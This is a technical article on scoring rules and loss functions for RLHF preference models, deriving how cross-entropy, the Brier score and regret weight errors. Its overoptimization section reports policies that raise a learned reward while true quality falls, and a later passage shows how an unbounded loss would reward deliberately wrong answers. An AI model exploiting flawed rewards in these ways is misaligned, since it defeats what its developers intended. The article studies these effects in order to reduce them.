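# Scoring rules for preference models that track downstream decision quality

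## Background: how preference models are trained, used and judged

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score. Developers of language models train reward models on human judgements, usually by showing people two responses to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. They then use the scores to choose among a language model's outputs or to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's question, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with other training stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers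 a program can check, and use preferences mostly for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

Fitting a reward model requires a loss function, a rule for how heavily to penalise each prediction. The standard choice, cross-entropy, scores predictions of which response an annotator will pick. Developers ultimately want a good language model, but cross-entropy does not measure that model's quality.

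### From a label to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The reward model learned from about 65,000 of these choices. Some interfaces also let annotators state how strong their preference is. Anthropic's researchers collected these ratings from crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but used them only to drop the weakest preferences. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally, so a mild preference and a strong one became the same label.

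Labels are also noisy. Stiennon's team trained its labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) cite a pair of summaries from Stiennon's data on which the annotators split 11 to 11. The best prediction for a single label on that pair is a probability of one half.

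Reward models therefore predict a probability, and nearly all of them do so with the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Let r(x, y) be the learned score of response y to prompt x, and let Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

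p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The probability p is one half when the two scores are equal and moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens. A reward model used this way is also a preference model, because it estimates the probability that one response is preferred to another.

The loss comes from maximum likelihood, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each label then contributes

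loss = −log(probability given to the observed preference),

which equals log(1 + e^(−Δ)) when the annotator picked A. This is cross-entropy, also known as log loss.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 3 and B at 2, so Δ = 1 and p = 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Training changes Δ in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is 1 − p = 0.27 in size for a label for A and p = 0.73 for a label for B. Labels for A raise Δ and labels for B lower it. If 73% of annotators prefer A, these changes cancel on average and Δ stays at 1. If every annotator prefers A, no labels lower Δ, and the loss keeps shrinking as Δ grows without limit.

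### What the scores mean

Scores of 103 and 102 would have given the same prediction as 3 and 2, because only the difference enters the formula. Preference data therefore determine scores only up to an added constant. In a reward model, that constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general rule that comparisons of scores are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Researchers choose the constant by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Changing the scale of the scores does change the prediction, and doubling them all would move p from 0.73 to 0.88.

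The learned reward r can be read as an estimate of a true reward r* only if some set of scores reproduces the annotators' choices. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to a third response C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both reward differences equal 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2 and annotators must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores reproduces their choices. The extreme case is a cycle, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by noting that ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, while the model has only nine free parameters to match them.

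Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. For each prompt there must be a positive function h such that the odds of preferring y to y′ equal h(y)/h(y′). The true reward is then r* = log h, up to an additive constant. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give two reasons real preferences violate this condition. Different attributes may decide different comparisons, which produces cycles, and different annotators may want different things.

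Training with cross-entropy still produces scores when the condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities are the closest to the annotators' real ones that a Bradley-Terry model can express. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence is averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often the data set compares it, so a pair that never occurs in the data has no weight.

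### Two ways to use the scores

A policy is the distribution over responses from which a language model samples. Best-of-N selection is one way to improve the policy without changing the language model. A developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Anthropic usually used N = 16 in its data collection. Only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation of r that preserves the order gives the same output. The standard formula for the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so moving further from the starting policy requires many more samples.

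The other way is to train the language model itself. KL-regularised training looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in training. The problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi state as

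π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is a rearrangement. Call the policy on the right-hand side π_r. For each prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best choice is π = π_r. Real training runs adjust the language model step by step with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and only approach this solution.

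Under this formula, a score difference of Δ between responses A and B multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(Δ/β), relative to the starting policy. With Δ = 1, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels because it multiplies Z(x) and every response's weight by the same factor. Doubling all the scores, however, has the same effect as halving β. If a reward model orders every response correctly but exaggerates the gaps, the exaggeration is harmless under best-of-N, but KL-regularised training then moves the policy further than the developer intended when choosing β.

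### How researchers judge a reward model

Training minimises a loss. Researchers then evaluate the model with a metric, which can be a different quantity and is normally computed on pairs held back from training. The usual metric for reward models is accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines accuracy against the true reward r*, counting a pair as correct if the reward model r orders it the same way as r*. The two definitions give different results when labels are noisy. On a pair where 73% of annotators prefer A, a perfect reward model is always right by Razin's definition but right only 73% of the time by the labels. Noisy labels therefore keep even a perfect model's measured accuracy below 100%. Stiennon's larger reward model agreed with labellers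 on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

Accuracy ignores the size of Δ, but calibration takes it into account by comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Among pairs to which a calibrated model gives p = 0.73, annotators choose the favoured response 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* checks calibration by plotting accuracy at each score difference against the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The check covers pairs like those in the training data and scores within the range tested, so it does not establish whether the models remain calibrated at the much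 higher scores that a policy reaches after long optimisation.

Regret measures the true value lost by optimising a policy against the learned score instead of the true reward, whereas cross-entropy, accuracy and calibration are measured on pairs of responses. Regret is J*(π*) − J*(π), where J* is a policy's expected true reward, π is the policy optimised against the learned score r, and π* is the policy optimised against the true reward r* under the same limit on KL divergence. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) divide this by the gap in expected true reward between the best and worst policies within the limit, so that regret runs from 0 to 1. Because finding those two policies is impractical, their experiments instead use the normalised drop ratio, which is the gain in true reward from optimising r divided by the gain from optimising r*. Unlike with regret,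 higher is better, and a ratio of 1 means that optimising r raised true reward as much as optimising r* did.

Computing J* for human annotators requires asking them about the new policy's responses, which is expensive. Researchers therefore often use a second reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model labels the training pairs and later scores the policy, so r* exists by construction.

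### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and found that light optimisation improved the summaries, while heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this failure using a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on them, and optimised policies against each. The learned score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. Optimisation past that peak, which raises the learned score but lowers the true reward, is called overoptimization. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square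 root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and also predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also considered the amount of data and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL limit or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer who wants to move the policy twice as far must therefore roughly square the number of comparisons.

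### Same loss, same accuracy, different policy

Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, but they found only weak evidence for this. Wen and colleagues found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than an inaccurate one if the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

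Two reward models can have the same loss and accuracy but lead to final policies of different quality. For example, suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the starting policy produces each response equally often. One reward model scores the responses correctly except that it swaps the scores of A and B. Another swaps only those of C and D. Both order five of the six pairs correctly and have an average cross-entropy of 0.56 over all six, compared with 0.44 for the true reward. But best-of-N with a large N returns B under the first model and A, the best response, under the second. KL-regularised training with β = 1 gives a regret of 0.41 under the first and 0.06 under the second.

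Loss and accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to prefer either model. What should a loss reward if the aim is a good policy?

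## Which errors each proper scoring rule penalises

At the very least, a loss should never make a false probability look better than the true one. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability η. A preference model that predicts p incurs a loss of ℓ₁(p) when the annotator picks A and ℓ₀(p) when the annotator picks B, so its expected loss is

L(η, p) = η ℓ₁(p) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(p).

The loss is a proper scoring rule if, for every η, the prediction p = η gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score for forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome: (1 − p)² if the annotator picks A and p² if the annotator picks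 B.

The slope of the expected loss shows that both cross-entropy and the Brier score are strictly proper:

- Cross-entropy: dL/dp = −η/p + (1 − η)/(1 − p) = (p − η) / (p(1 − p))
- Brier score: dL/dp = −2η(1 − p) + 2(1 − η)p = 2(p − η)

Each slope is negative when p is below η and positive when p is above it, so the only minimum is at p = η.

Some natural losses, such as absolute error, are not proper. If η is the true probability of the outcome and p is the predicted probability, the expected absolute error is η(1 − p) + (1 − η)p. This is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 1 whenever η is above one half. If 73% of annotators prefer A, a model trained on absolute error learns to predict A with certainty. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that the square is the only power of the absolute difference that is proper.

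The error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is proper but not strictly proper. It assigns 1 to a pair ordered wrongly and 0 to a pair ordered correctly. If the true probability η is 0.73, every prediction above one half has an expected error of 0.27, the lowest possible, so predicting 0.51 or 0.99 scores as well as predicting 0.73.

### The curve behind each rule

Many losses are strictly proper. Leonard Savage described all of them for a finite set of outcomes in 1971, building on work by John McCarthy. Let H(η) = L(η, η) be the expected loss of a perfect prediction. Even the best possible model has this loss, because annotators disagree.

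For a fixed prediction p, the expected loss L(η, p) is a straight line in η. If the rule is proper, the curve H never rises above that line and meets it at η = p. The line is therefore the tangent to H at p, and H must be concave, meaning that it bends downwards. The height of the tangent at η = 1 is the loss when the annotator picks A, and its height at η = 0 is the loss when the annotator picks B:

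ℓ₁(p) = H(p) + (1 − p) H′(p)

ℓ₀(p) = H(p) − p H′(p)

Conversely, any concave curve defines a proper rule through its tangents. The rule is strictly proper if the curve is strictly concave, meaning it has no straight stretches.

The excess loss is the expected loss of predicting p minus that of predicting the true probability η. On the graph, it is the vertical gap at η between the tangent drawn at p and the curve H. This gap is a Bregman divergence. For cross-entropy, H is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), and the gap is the KL divergence of the prediction from the true probability. For the Brier score, H is η(1 − η) and the gap is (p − η)². For the error rate, H consists of two straight lines that meet at a peak at one half, so all predictions on the same side of one half share a tangent and have the same expected loss.

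### Errors at thresholds

Excess loss depends on the curvature of H between the predicted and true probabilities. A second representation describes this curvature in terms of simple errors.

A person must bet on whether an annotator will pick response A or response B. A losing bet on A costs c and a losing bet on B costs 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. If the annotator picks A with probability η, a bet on A costs c(1 − η) on average and a bet on B costs (1 − c)η, so A is the better bet if and only if η > c. A bettor who trusts the preference model bets on A when the model's predicted probability p is greater than c. The model's error harms this bettor only if p and η lie on opposite sides of c, and the extra cost is then |η − c| on average.

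Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, proved that essentially every proper rule for two outcomes is a weighted mixture of these costs. Buja and colleagues credit earlier versions of the result to Savage and to Shuford, Albert and Massengill. A weight function ω(c) gives the weight at each threshold, and

excess loss = ∫ |η − c| ω(c) dc, taken over the thresholds c between p and η.

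The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Where H is smooth, ω(c) equals −H″(c), the rate at which the curve bends at c. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) explains how the two representations are related and extends the threshold form from probabilities to estimates of other quantities.

The table gives the weights for four losses. Exponential loss comes from boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a strong one. Buja and colleagues converted it to the probability scale, where it equals √((1 − p)/p) when the annotator picks A.

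| Loss | ω(c) | Weight at c = 0.5 | Weight at c = 0.9 | Weight at c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | all at c = 0.5 | all of it | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross-entropy | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Exponential loss | 1/(2(c(1 − c))^(3/2)) | 4 | 19 | 508 |

Apart from constant factors, these losses belong to one family, whose weight is c(1 − c) raised to a power. The power is 0 for the Brier score, −1 for cross-entropy and −3/2 for exponential loss. As the power increases, the weight concentrates around one half and the loss approaches the error rate.

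Which response in a preference pair counts as A is arbitrary, and swapping the names turns p into 1 − p. A loss that ignores the names must therefore give c and 1 − c the same weight. Other prediction problems can use unequal weights. A hospital, for instance, may care more about missing a disease than about a false alarm.

### Two wrong predictions

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A. One preference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99. Both order the pair correctly, so both are 90% accurate on the pair's labels. Their excess losses are as follows.

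| Loss | Excess loss of predicting 0.6 | Excess loss of predicting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.226 | 0.144 |
| Exponential loss | 0.257 | 0.485 |

When the true probability is 0.9, a prediction of 0.6 misleads bettors whose thresholds lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and a prediction of 0.99 misleads those with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the excess loss is 11 times as large for 0.6 as for 0.99. Cross-entropy gives much more weight to thresholds near 1, which cuts the ratio to 1.6. Exponential loss gives them more weight still, which makes the excess loss larger for 0.99 than for 0.6.

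Cross-entropy and exponential loss are both strictly proper, but they can rank the same reward models differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, for forecasts in general, every strictly proper rule ranks the perfect forecaster first, but two such rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The choice of held-out loss therefore determines which kind of error counts as worse when comparing two reward models.

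### Scoring rules as decision problems

A proper scoring rule can be chosen to suit the decisions a forecast will inform. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, considers someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive or walk, or accept a bet, but she does not yet know which decisions she will face. She can evaluate her estimate by averaging the losses it would cause across the decisions she expects. By Schervish's theorem, that average is a proper scoring rule. The rule's weight at a threshold c reflects how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold and how much is at stake. Levinstein concludes that no single rule is right for everyone, because people expect different decisions.

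Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, state an exact correspondence between proper scoring rules and decision problems when scores and payoffs are bounded, which they credit to earlier papers by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Hu and Wu. Every decision problem gives a proper rule. The decision maker takes the action that would be best if the prediction were true, and the score is the payoff she receives. No other prediction leads her to a better action on average than the true probability does, so the score is proper. Every bounded proper rule also gives a decision problem, in which the action is to announce a probability and the payoff is the score.

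Accuracy corresponds to a simple decision. In Hartline and colleagues' example, a person receives 1 for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. She carries it when the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. Suppose half the days are rainy, and the forecast is 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. Its Brier score is about 0.25, almost the same as that of a constant 50% forecast, but she makes the wrong choice every day. Similarly, a reward model that scored each preferred response very slightly below the rejected one would have a cross-entropy close to that of a coin flip but an accuracy of zero.

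Cross-entropy falls outside the bounded correspondence because the loss from a label for A grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the matching decision maker's losses are also unbounded. This matters when a scoring rule becomes part of a training reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability s of being correct, honest confidence gives an expected reward of s − s(1 − s) = s², so answers that are more likely to be correct always have a higher expected reward.

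If cross-entropy replaces the Brier score, a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, while an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better by deliberately answering wrongly. With the Brier score, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success on a set of multi-step questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when training on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% rather than 63.0%.

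Cross-entropy weights errors as if the developer were betting on annotators' labels, with large stakes on nearly certain pairs. But developers use reward models to decide which responses a language model should produce, and they did not choose cross-entropy with that decision in mind.

### From probabilities to scores

A preference model computes p from the score difference Δ, so its training loss has two parts: a scoring rule for probabilities and a link between probabilities and scores. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call the combination a composite loss. With the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in Δ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is then

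(p − y) · ω(p) · p(1 − p).

For cross-entropy, ω(p) cancels p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss is p − y, the gap between prediction and label. The Brier score multiplies this gap by 2p(1 − p), and exponential loss multiplies it by 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). Each multiplier has the same value at Δ and −Δ. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) proves that, for a whole class of losses based on score differences, the slope equals that of cross-entropy times a symmetric function.

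The multipliers matter most when the label contradicts a confident prediction. The table shows the size of the slope when the annotator picks A.

| Predicted probability of A | Score difference Δ | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 50 |

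Under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude at most 1 for any single label. Under exponential loss, the gradient is unbounded, so a few labels that contradict the model's predictions can dominate training. Under the Brier score, the gradient nearly vanishes when a label contradicts a confident prediction. This protects the model if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but if the model is wrong, training can barely correct it, and a single label isn't enough to tell which case applies.

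The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference Δ depends on the link as much as on the scoring rule. With the logistic link, the rule √((1 − p)/p) becomes exponential loss. Every smooth strictly proper rule has a canonical link, which makes the slope p − y. With its canonical link, √((1 − p)/p) becomes (√(Δ² + 4) − Δ)/2 when the label favours A, and the slope never exceeds 1 in size. This link also changes the probability assigned to a given score difference, so score differences no longer equal log-odds.

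The link also changes which errors look serious. For a small error in probability, Buja and colleagues give the excess loss as roughly ½ω(η)(p − η)². An error of δ in the score difference shifts the probability by about η(1 − η)δ. Under cross-entropy it therefore costs about

½ η(1 − η) δ².

A small error of δ in the score difference between two responses raises expected cross-entropy by about 0.125δ² when annotators split evenly and 0.005δ² when 99% of them agree. Cross-entropy therefore penalises the same score error 25 times less on the one-sided pair, even though it penalises errors in probability most heavily on such pairs. The factor is about 640 for the Brier score and 5 for exponential loss. KL-regularised training uses scores, so an error of δ distorts the policy's odds equally whether annotators were divided or almost unanimous.

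### How much properness constrains preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The exact solution of KL-regularised training implies that if a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises cross-entropy directly over policies.

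Zhou, Zhang and colleagues connect DPO to Savage's theory in *DPO Unchained* (2025, first titled *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*). They observe that three parts of DPO come from the same scoring rule. Cross-entropy scores the predictions, the logistic function is its canonical link, and the KL penalty is its Bregman divergence. They show that a designer can choose each part separately, using one proper loss to define the penalty for leaving the starting policy, another to score the predictions, and a separate function to turn reward differences into choice probabilities.

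Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that some strictly proper loss connects any strictly increasing training loss ψ with any strictly increasing model of human choice. The loss ψ need not be convex, although most variants of DPO use convex losses. The researchers conclude that designers of such methods need not tie their loss to a particular theory of how people choose.

A developer who also wants to read probabilities from the scores has less of that freedom. A proper loss has two halves, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, and the theorem matches ψ to only one of them. Preference training uses the same function to score labels for A and labels for B, and this determines what the scores mean. For example, suppose the loss is e^(−Δ) for a label for A and e^Δ for a label for B. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest at Δ = 1.10, half the log-odds. The logistic function would convert that score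 difference into a probability of 75%. The two responses are in the correct order, but the developer must double Δ before applying the logistic function to recover the true probability. Without that correction, KL-regularised training would move the policy less than it would with Bradley-Terry scores at the same β.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in one small experiment on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They compared three versions of a non-convex loss with exponential loss, using another language model as judge. The non-convex versions won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons, averaged over two runs. Non-convex losses can therefore work, but the differences are too small and the runs too few to recommend one. The experiment also did not include cross-entropy.

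### When the choice of loss matters

The choice between strictly proper losses affects the result only when data are limited or no set of scores reproduces the annotators' true probabilities on every pair in the data. Otherwise, those probabilities minimise every strictly proper loss, so cross-entropy, the Brier score and exponential loss produce the same p for each pair and, after allowing for the link function, the same score differences.

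When data are scarce, cross-entropy is the better choice, provided the model is correct. A label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so labels on one-sided pairs are less noisy than labels on even ones. Cross-entropy's weight, 1/(p(1 − p)), is the reciprocal of that variance, so it weights each label by its precision. By this standard, the Brier score gives one-sided pairs too little weight and exponential loss gives them too much. This is the usual statistical argument for maximum likelihood, which is most efficient in large samples when the model is correct. Buja and colleagues doubt that efficiency should decide the choice, because they consider bias from a wrong model the more serious problem with data of this kind.

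When a preference model is wrong, the choice of scoring rule can change which response ranks first. Suppose annotators always prefer A to C, prefer B to C 80% of the time, and prefer B to A 57% of the time, and that the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these choices, because a model that predicts B usually beats A must also predict that B beats C more often than A does. Even with unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy scores A about 0.10 above B, while minimising the Brier score puts B about 0.14 above A. Best-of-N with a large N would therefore return A under cross-entropy and B under the Brier score.

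The slopes of the two losses explain the difference. When every pair is equally common, cross-entropy ranks responses by their total share of wins. A wins 100% of its comparisons with C and 43% of those with B, for a total of 143. B wins 80% of its comparisons with C and 57% of those with A, for a total of 137, so cross-entropy ranks A first. The slope of the Brier score multiplies each gap between prediction and label by 2p(1 − p). That factor is about 0.18 for the comparisons with C, where the fitted probabilities are near 0.9, and 0.5 for the comparison between A and B. The comparison between A and B therefore counts almost three times as much, and B wins it, so the Brier score ranks B first. Neither ranking is a mistake, because no true reward r* reproduces these choices and the two losses weight disagreements with the data differently.

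When a model cannot fit every probability, Buja and colleagues recommend concentrating the weight ω around the threshold at which someone will act and accepting larger errors elsewhere. They expect this to help rigid models, such as linear ones, more than flexible models that can fit almost anything. A large reward model is flexible in how it processes a response, but it must still give each response a single score, however many parameters it has, so reweighting could still help. Reweighting requires knowing where errors harm decisions, however, and a policy that chooses among many responses does not act at one fixed threshold of preference probability.

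## The loss that policy optimisation implies

KL-regularised training turns all the scores for a prompt into a policy rather than acting at a threshold, so the loss from a scoring error depends on how much it changes that policy. A short derivation gives this loss exactly. It has the same form as the excess loss of a proper scoring rule, but it weights errors differently from cross-entropy.

### Regret as a divergence between policies

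For a single prompt, let the value of a policy π be its expected true reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E_π[r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The ideal policy π* maximises this value. The learned policy π_r maximises the same expression with the learned scores r in place of r*. Regret is J(π*) − J(π_r). This version of regret penalises each policy's distance from the starting policy π₀, whereas the earlier version set the same limit on that distance for every policy.

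The exact solution of KL-regularised training gives π* = π₀ · exp(r*/β)/Z*, where Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r* = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z*.

Substituting this into J(π) makes π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z* + β E_π[log(π*/π₀)] − β E_π[log(π/π₀)]

= β log Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π = π*. Therefore

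regret = β · KL(π_r ‖ π*).

With many prompts, regret is this quantity averaged over them. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity for any policy, so it also holds when training stops before reaching π_r.

The divergence in this direction, KL(π_r ‖ π*), averages over responses from the learned policy, so regret is high when that policy often produces responses the ideal policy would rarely produce. Suppose the ideal policy gives some response 1% of the time. If the reward model overscores that response without limit, the learned policy produces nothing else, and regret approaches β log 100, or about 4.6β. If the reward model underscores it without limit, the policy never produces it, and regret approaches only about 0.01β.

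### The same structure as a proper scoring rule

The highest value that any policy can reach, if the scores r are correct, is

V(r) = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the expectation is over responses from the starting policy. V is a smoothed maximum. It approaches the highest score as β shrinks and the average score as β grows.

Raising the score of one response by a small amount raises V by that amount times π_r(y), so the slopes of V are the probabilities of the learned policy. The tangent to V at r therefore has height V(r) + E_{π_r}[r* − r] at r*. Since V(r) = E_{π_r}[r] − β · KL(π_r ‖ π₀), this height is exactly J(π_r), the value that the learned policy achieves. The best achievable value is V(r*), and regret is the gap between the two:

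regret = V(r*) − V(r) − E_{π_r}[r* − r].

This loss is the Bregman divergence of V. Under a proper scoring rule, the excess loss from predicting p when the true probability is η is the gap at η between the curve H and its tangent at p. Here the true rewards replace η, the learned scores replace p, and V replaces H. V is convex while H is concave, because V measures value and H measures loss. Hong and colleagues use the same fact in their proofs.

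KL-regularised training also fits Hartline and colleagues' account of scoring rules as decision problems. The action is a policy π, and the payoff is J(π), which is linear in the true rewards r*. So a developer who is unsure of r* does best, on average, by training on the expected rewards. The negative payoff is therefore a proper loss for reporting expected rewards.

### Small errors cost their variance

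When r is close to r*, the curvature of V determines the gap. The second derivative of V in the direction of the error r − r* is the variance of that error divided by β, so

regret ≈ Var(r − r*) / (2β),

with the variance taken under the ideal policy. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the variance unchanged, as it should, because the constant does not affect the policy.

An exact version holds for errors of any size:

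regret = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t · Var_t(r − r*) dt,

where Var_t is the variance under the policy that would be optimal if the rewards lay a fraction t of the way from r* to r. If the variance stays roughly constant along the way, the integral gives the factor of one half. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, express regret through the variance under a single intermediate policy, with the looser factor 1/β.

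Because regret depends on the squared error in the rewards, it falls faster with more labels than earlier bounds implied. Those bounds used the average absolute error, which typically falls as 1/√n with n labels, while the squared error falls as 1/n. Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many labels, rather than a hundred times. Zhao and colleagues prove this faster rate for small regret, given enough data on the relevant responses, and show that no method can improve on it in general. The rate also assumes that the model can represent the true reward. When it cannot, some error remains however many labels there are, and in Hong and colleagues' bounds a lasting error of size ζ adds regret in proportion to ζ²/β.

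### Two differences from cross-entropy

Cross-entropy works with pairs, so a comparison requires writing the variance as a sum over pairs. Let Δ* be the true reward difference between responses y and y′, and let μ(y, y′) be the share of training comparisons that involve this pair. Summing over all pairs of different responses to a prompt, for small errors,

regret ≈ (1/2β) Σ π*(y) π*(y′) (Δ − Δ*)²

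excess cross-entropy ≈ ½ Σ μ(y, y′) p(1 − p) (Δ − Δ*)².

The second line averages the earlier small-error formula over the training pairs. Both lines add up squared errors in the score difference, with different weights.

Cross-entropy weights a pair by how often annotators compared it, whereas regret weights it by how likely the ideal policy is to produce both responses. How much these weights differ depends on β. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(1/β). Pairs sampled from the starting policy may therefore represent the ideal policy well at β = 1 and very badly at β = 0.1.

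The other difference is how much nearly certain pairs count. Cross-entropy's factor p(1 − p) makes the same score error count 25 times less on a pair split 99 to 1 than on an even pair. Regret has no such factor, but the ideal policy sometimes reduces the weight of these pairs in a similar way, because it rarely produces a response that annotators almost always reject. The reductions match exactly when there are only two responses, the starting policy makes them equally likely, and β = 1. The ideal policy then produces each response as often as annotators prefer it, so excess cross-entropy is the KL divergence of the prediction from the truth, KL(η ‖ p), and regret is the reverse, KL(p ‖ η).

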